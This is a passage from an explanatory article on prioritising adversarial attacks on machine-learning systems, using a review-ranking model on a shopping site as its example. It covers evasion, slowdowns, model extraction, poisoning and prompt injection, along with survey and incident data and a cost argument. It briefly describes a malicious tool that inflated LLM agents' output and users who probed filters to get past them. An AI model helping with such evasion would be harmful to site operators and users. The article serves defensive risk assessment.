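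If this explanation is right, one word in a questionnaire accounts for the whole gap of about 1.5 points between the email filter and the review model. It would also settle the question about retraining. With an impact of 0.8, evasion's old success rate on the review model must have been at least 0.748, so its corrected score is at most 2.40 and evasion falls to fourth place.

### A sensitivity check

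A team can find out how much its ranking depends on any one answer by changing the answers and running the calculation again:

1. Save the original answers and ranking, and decide how many attacks the team has time to address.
2. Move one answer up by one step, for example from "Medium" to "High", and recalculate everything, including the scaling and the rules that remove impossible attacks.
3. Return to the original answers and move the same one down by one step.
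4. Repeat this for all 29 answers about feasibility and harm. This takes at most 58 runs, and fewer in practice because some answers are already at the end of their scale.
5. Record each attack's highest and lowest rank, and how often it stays among those the team would address.
6. Repeat the original calculation with a different ε, without the least feasible attack, and with the highest harm rating in place of the combined one.

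The first five steps test the owner's answers, and the last step tests the designers' choices. An outsider can't run the whole check on the review model, but the published scores are enough to check the harm ratings if the labels go up in steps of 0.2.

A score can't exceed ten times the impact, so the harm rating must be at least 0.6 for evasion, which scored 5.984, and at least 0.4 for the slowdowns and model extraction. This limits how far one step can move each score. The two evasion attacks share a rating, as do the two slowdowns.

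| Attack | Published score | Lowest possible score after one step down | Highest possible score after one step up | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion with decision-only feedback | 5.984 | 3.99 | 7.98 | Always 1 |
| Evasion using a substitute model | 5.593 | 3.73 | 7.46 | Always 2 |
| Slowdown using measured delays | 2.849 | 1.42 | 4.27 | 3 or lower |
| Slowdown using a substitute model | 2.737 | 1.37 | 4.11 | 4 or lower |
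| Model extraction | 2.682 | 1.34 | 4.02 | 3 or lower |

The two evasion attacks stay in the top two places whichever harm rating changes. If the site's developers have time for only two attacks, they can be fairly confident in choosing these, based on these ratings alone. The order of the other three means very little, because extraction moves up to third if the owner rates it one step higher or rates slowdowns one step lower.

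Changing one answer at a time can miss changes in the ranking that appear only when two answers change together. If the owner rated evasion one step lower and slowdowns one step higher, the higher-scoring slowdown attack could rise to 4.27 while the higher-scoring evasion attack fell to 3.99. If evasion's original rating was 0.8, as the matching scores suggest, that evasion attack would fall only to 4.49 and stay first, but the slowdown attack would still overtake the second evasion attack.

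With 29 answers there are too many combinations to try by hand, but a Monte Carlo simulation can change several answers at random, recalculate the ranking and repeat this thousands of times. *Cyber Risk Quantification for Adversarial Machine Learning Attack* (2026) applies the technique to evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks to help organisations compare defences and decide where to spend money. For a ranking, the output could be the share of runs in which each attack stays in the top two.

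That share depends on how often the program assumes an owner is wrong, so it isn't the probability that the ranking is right. It also doesn't account for a harm that nobody asked about or a success rate that doesn't apply to the system. It is mainly useful for showing which answers to check first. The review model's developers could start by asking colleagues in sales how much damage a manipulated review and a slow one would each do.

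## Do published attacks and practitioners' opinions show what attackers will do?

A published success rate of 0.7 means that an attack worked in 70% of somebody's trials. A team that ranks attacks by likelihood also needs to know whether anyone will try. For one system over one year, the chance of harm is roughly:

Chance of harm = chance that someone tries × chance that the attempt works on this system

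FRAME estimates only the second part. Its scores compare what would happen if the fake buyer tried every attack, but real attackers choose which attacks to try. A dishonest seller gains a lot by moving a review to the top of a page and very little by making the whole site slow. Suppose there is a 50% chance that someone tries to move a review this year and a 1% chance that someone tries to slow the site. Multiplying FRAME's scores of 5.984 and 2.849 by these invented chances raises the ratio between them from about 2 to about 100.

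Evidence about attackers comes from research papers, surveys and records of real attacks, and these sources often disagree.

### What the experiments measure

To build FRAME's dataset, Shapira and colleagues searched academic databases for papers published since 2010 in leading conferences and journals. They then used ChatGPT-4o to read each paper and write a separate record for each combination of attack version and field. A paper that tests a white-box and a black-box attack on both text and images yields four records.

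Computer vision accounts for 56% of the papers and cybersecurity for 21%. Over 80% of the records describe integrity attacks, and only 4% describe availability attacks. Among records of attacks on text models, 94% concern integrity and most of the rest concern privacy. The review model reads text, so FRAME can have found hardly any records of slowdown attacks on similar models. The success rates behind its two slowdown scores probably came from records that matched much less closely.

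Shapira and colleagues checked 50 random records by hand and gave them an average accuracy score of 0.8. That is decent for automatic extraction, but a random sample of 50 would contain only about two availability records, with a 13% chance of containing none. Mistakes also matter more when there are few records. One wrong success rate can change FRAME's average by at most 0.005 if there are 200 records, but by up to 0.2 if there are five.

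Another problem with slowdowns is that success has no natural threshold. An evasion attack either changes the model's answer or doesn't, but a slowdown can be any size. Zhou and colleagues' malicious tool made agents' output 65 to 658 times longer, so it always succeeded if success means at least a tenfold increase, but not if it means at least a 500-fold one.

Even a reliable laboratory success rate can mislead a team whose system has monitoring. Suppose an evasion attack works 90% of the time but needs 500 posted reviews, and the shopping site has a 1% chance of catching the attacker at each post. The attacker has about a 0.7% chance (0.99⁵⁰⁰) of posting all 500 without being caught, so the attack succeeds about 0.6% of the time. An attack prepared on a substitute model might work only 40% of the time, but it needs just one post, so it succeeds about 39.6% of the time. FRAME, which doesn't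 include query volume, ranked the first kind of evasion above the second.

The selection of papers probably also raises the rates, because researchers have more reason to submit attacks that work and leading conferences have more reason to accept them.

There is still a good case for using the data, because most owners don't know how often a backdoor works and a rate from a loosely similar system is better than a guess. Failure in the laboratory is particularly informative, since if researchers with full access and plenty of time can't get an attack to work, a customer with one account probably can't either. Errors in the published rates also have a limited effect on the score. Raising the rate from 0.6 to 0.9 raises an attack's score by half, whereas raising the owner's harm rating from 0.2 to 1.0 multiplies it by five. The rates can therefore help a team estimate whether an attempt would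 work, provided the team adjusts for its own monitoring, but not whether anybody will make the attempt.

### What practitioners expect

People who run machine-learning systems might know more about what attackers will do. In 2020 Kumar and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations about the attacks they feared, and they feared poisoning most. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues followed this with an anonymous questionnaire of 139 practitioners, reported in *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022).

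Twenty-four of them (17.3%) had seen someone get around one of their AI systems or workflows. When asked what had happened, only five described an attack on machine learning:

- Job applicants had flooded a recruitment system to find out what worked.
- Two people described image-recognition errors in self-driving vehicles, but doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose.
- Workers who labelled training data felt threatened by automation, and stalled or sabotaged the labelling.
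- One reply mentioned retraining a system to give false outputs, without further detail.

Of the other 19, six described data breaches and four described ordinary attacks, such as criminals using the company's computers to mine cryptocurrency. Nine gave too little detail to classify.

Poisoning, the most feared attack in 2020, accounted for two reports among 139 people. The survey can't give a reliable rate, because the researchers recruited through their own contacts and online communities, and some people they approached declined because the subject seemed irrelevant to them. But it does show how much concern can differ from experience. Participants who had seen a circumvention were not measurably more worried about any particular attack. Those who expected to be targeted were more worried about poisoning and evasion, and people who knew more about adversarial machine learning also tended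 to be more concerned.

A poll of specialists will therefore tend to produce higher ratings than a poll of ordinary developers, even if both groups work on the same systems. The specialists' concern may still be justified, because someone who has studied poisoning may recognise a danger that colleagues have missed.

The reasons practitioners gave are more useful than their ratings. Among those who dismissed poisoning, the most common reason, coded 14 times, was that outsiders couldn't reach the training data. Others said that their models had no public interface, or changed so often that a stolen copy would soon be worthless. These are facts about particular systems, much like the answers to FRAME's questionnaire, and they are lost when the ratings are averaged into one industry ranking.

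One participant had watched users test different comments to learn what triggered the company's spam and abuse filters, then share the results so that others could get past them. These users needed no algorithm, and their method is close to the fake buyer's.

Grosse and colleagues asked about poisoning, backdoors, evasion, membership inference and model stealing, but not about slowdowns. Their survey therefore can't show whether owners are right to worry less about slowdowns.

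### A vote checked against incidents

A newer and larger poll covers applications built on language models. OWASP (2026) announced that it drew on hundreds of experts for its latest Top 10 for these applications and, for the first time, tested their judgement against thousands of real incidents. The project's leaders gave the experts' vote three-quarters of the weight and the incidents one-quarter, according to ReversingLabs, a software-security company that interviewed the project's co-founder, Steve Wilson. The leaders collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm caused by AI. Automatic classifiers sorted 6,639 of these, and the remaining 14% had too little detail to classify.

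The rankings from the vote and from the incidents differed most on two entries. Practitioners voted prompt injection the top risk, but it would have missed the top ten if ranked on incidents alone. Misinformation, meaning here a model's own false or misleading answers, ranked near the bottom in the vote but near the top on incidents. In the final list, prompt injection stayed first and misinformation rose from ninth to seventh.

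The weights largely decided this outcome. Suppose, using invented figures with the same pattern, that prompt injection gets 10 points from the vote and 0 from the incidents, and misinformation gets 2 and 9. With OWASP's weights of three-quarters for the vote and one-quarter for the incidents, prompt injection leads by 7.5 to 3.75. Misinformation would overtake it only if the incidents had more than 47% of the weight. OWASP was cautious because it thought one noisy year of data shouldn't override the judgement of hundreds of practitioners. That is sensible for a first attempt, though the choice of exactly one-quarter is still a judgement.

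OWASP attributes the low count for prompt injection to defence. It says teams "fight injection hard" (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*), so fewer successful attacks reach a public database. This is plausible, but it's dangerous to rely on without a test. If we treat many incidents as proof of high risk and few incidents as proof that defences are working, no count could ever lower an entry's rank. Researchers could test the explanation by comparing companies with strong and weak defences, or by counting blocked attempts as well as successful ones.

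The high count for misinformation may include incidents with no attacker. For example, a model can waste an engineer's afternoon by inventing a software flaw and filing an urgent ticket. OWASP ranks risks of every kind, including accidents, so a team ranking attacks can't use the incident counts to measure what attackers do.

The list does give owners a reason to take availability seriously. "Unbounded consumption", which includes attacks that run up costs or exhaust a service, rose from tenth to sixth. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) attributes the rise to a new emphasis on attackers who can trigger expensive computation at almost no cost to themselves. The published accounts don't separate the effect of the vote from that of the incidents, so the rise may reflect greater concern, more attacks or both.

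### The argument that most of these attacks are unlikely

Some researchers think the field has overrated the threat as a whole. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) argue in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that most companies shouldn't pay for robust models, which are trained to resist manipulated inputs. Robust training can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation, and the resulting model usually makes more mistakes on unmanipulated inputs.

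Their argument starts with a break-even calculation. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy that the robust model gives up. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, while the robust model is wrong no more often on attacks than on anything else. If all errors cost the same, the robust model is worth having, before training costs, only if:

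z < A × p

If accuracy is 95% and attacks make up 1% of inputs, the robust model can lose at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy. If only one input in 10,000 is an attack, that limit falls below 0.01 points.

Errors rarely cost the same, as Raff and colleagues acknowledge. A bank can pursue an honest borrower who should never have received a loan, but a fraudster may have moved the money abroad. If an error caused by an attack costs r times as much as an ordinary one, their equation gives a limit of:

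z < r × p × A / (1 − p + r × p)

With one attack in 10,000 inputs and r at 100, the limit is again about 0.94 points. Rare attacks can therefore justify an expensive defence if each one does enough harm. A team needs estimates of both frequency and harm to decide whether the defence is justified.

Raff and colleagues also argue that other measures often work better than changing the model. A company can sign its training data cryptographically to detect any later alteration. It can use differential privacy, which limits how much a model reveals about any one training record. It can also keep a model away from people who have a reason to attack it. Raff and colleagues accept that some combinations of attack and attacker are realistic enough to justify a robust model, and they expect more attacks on a fraud detector that deals with customers than on an internal tool.

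Recent incidents support much of this. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, a report for the security company VulnCheck, Garrity (2026) found that 28 of the flaws newly known to be under attack in the first half of the year were in AI products. Attackers broke in through software flaws in LangFlow, a tool for building AI workflows, then stole login credentials, installed cryptocurrency miners and tried to reach other machines. None of this required an adversarial input to fool a model, and an attacker who can take over the server has little reason to craft one.

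OWASP's contributors now also accept something like the second half of the argument. Invicti quotes their advice to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled" and to limit the damage when someone fools it. But they advise this because they expect attacks to succeed, whereas Raff and colleagues rely partly on attacks being rare. The low count of prompt injections is consistent with both views.

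VulnCheck's figures can't show that evasion is rare, either, because they cover only flaws with a CVE entry, and a reworded review that reaches the top of a page wouldn't have one. For the shopping site, the argument is weakest against the attacks that FRAME ranked first. Anyone can post a review, sellers profit from manipulation, and the participant in Grosse and colleagues' survey had already seen users probing a similar filter. The site can't assume that nobody will try these attacks, though it may still do better with a limit on posts per account than with a robust model.

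### How often attackers use known flaws in ordinary software

Ordinary software has far better records, and they show how large the gap can be between a possible attack and a real one. In 2025 researchers and others published working or supposedly working exploits for more than 10,000 of that year's flaws, according to VulnCheck (2026). Attackers had used only 422 of the year's 40,000 or more flaws by the end of it, as CyberScoop reported. Even if every one of the 422 had a public exploit, attackers used no more than about 4% of the flaws that had one. (Many of the exploits were AI-generated code that didn't work, which accounts for some of the gap.)

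Publication is therefore weak evidence that attackers are using an attack. This matters for machine learning, where nearly every attack a team might rank comes from a paper.

Garrity puts the share of flaws exploited at 1.4% for the first half of 2026, down from 2.7% in the second half of 2023. The 1.4% is the number of flaws newly known to be under attack in the first half of 2026 (495) divided by the number published in the same period. Many of the 495 may have been published earlier, and attackers may yet use some of the new flaws, so 1.4% is not the chance that a new flaw will be attacked.

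Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of exploited flaws, does not calculate the ratio of exploited to published flaws, because the number published can rise without any change in what attackers do. More organisations can now issue CVE numbers, and AI tools are finding far more flaws than people used to.

The number of attacks, which is what a security team has to deal with, can also rise while the share of flaws exploited stays steady. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, reported that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 flaws for 2026 by 13 November, with the exploited share still near 1.4%. Taken at face value, that means about 1,400 exploited flaws, compared with the 884 that VulnCheck added to its list in all of 2025. Other counts show different rates of growth. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, reported a 37% rise in additions to CISA's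 list, while Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, reported Google's figure of almost 100%.

Using 1.4% in FRAME as the chance that someone tries an attack on a model would be a mistake, because a CVE entry describes one flaw in one product, whereas "evasion" covers thousands of possible attacks on any model that accepts inputs. Somebody somewhere is almost certain to try evasion, but the chance that anyone tries it on a given internal model may be close to zero.

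### Attacks that nobody records

An attack enters a public record only if someone notices the effect, recognises it as an attack and reports it. Suppose attackers carry out 100 slowdowns and 100 hidden manipulations of reviews. Staff notice 90 of the slowdowns and 10 of the manipulations, then recognise and report a tenth of what they notice. The record will contain nine slowdowns and one manipulation, although the two were equally common.

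Incident records are therefore likely to overrepresent visible availability attacks, while FRAME's collection of papers contains very few availability attacks of any kind. Averaging the two sources would not cancel out the errors, because the size of each error is unknown.

Even records of exploited software flaws are far from complete. VulnCheck runs real vulnerable machines as decoys and watches them for attacks. In the first half of 2026 it saw attackers use 61 of the 495 newly exploited flaws against these decoys, but CISA's list contained only 12 of those 61. The counts also depend on who is looking for attacks. Website-management systems such as WordPress accounted for a third of newly exploited flaws, and two WordPress security firms, Patchstack and Wordfence, were the first to report 90 of the 495. WordPress plugins may well attract more attacks than other software, but more people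 are also looking for attacks on them.

A decoy works because attacks on it leave traces even if no customer complains. The shopping site could collect similar evidence about its own attackers. Its logs would show accounts that repeatedly post slightly different versions of the same review, which is direct evidence of attempts, including failed ones. To look for successful attacks that nobody noticed, the developers could have people check 1,000 randomly chosen top-ranked reviews for manipulation. If the checkers found none, the true share of top-ranked reviews that are manipulated would probably be below 0.3%, by the usual statistical rule of dividing three by the sample size.

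That figure holds only if the checkers recognise every manipulated review they see. The developers could test this by slipping in 20 manipulated reviews of their own. If the checkers caught only 10, the limit would double to about 0.6%.
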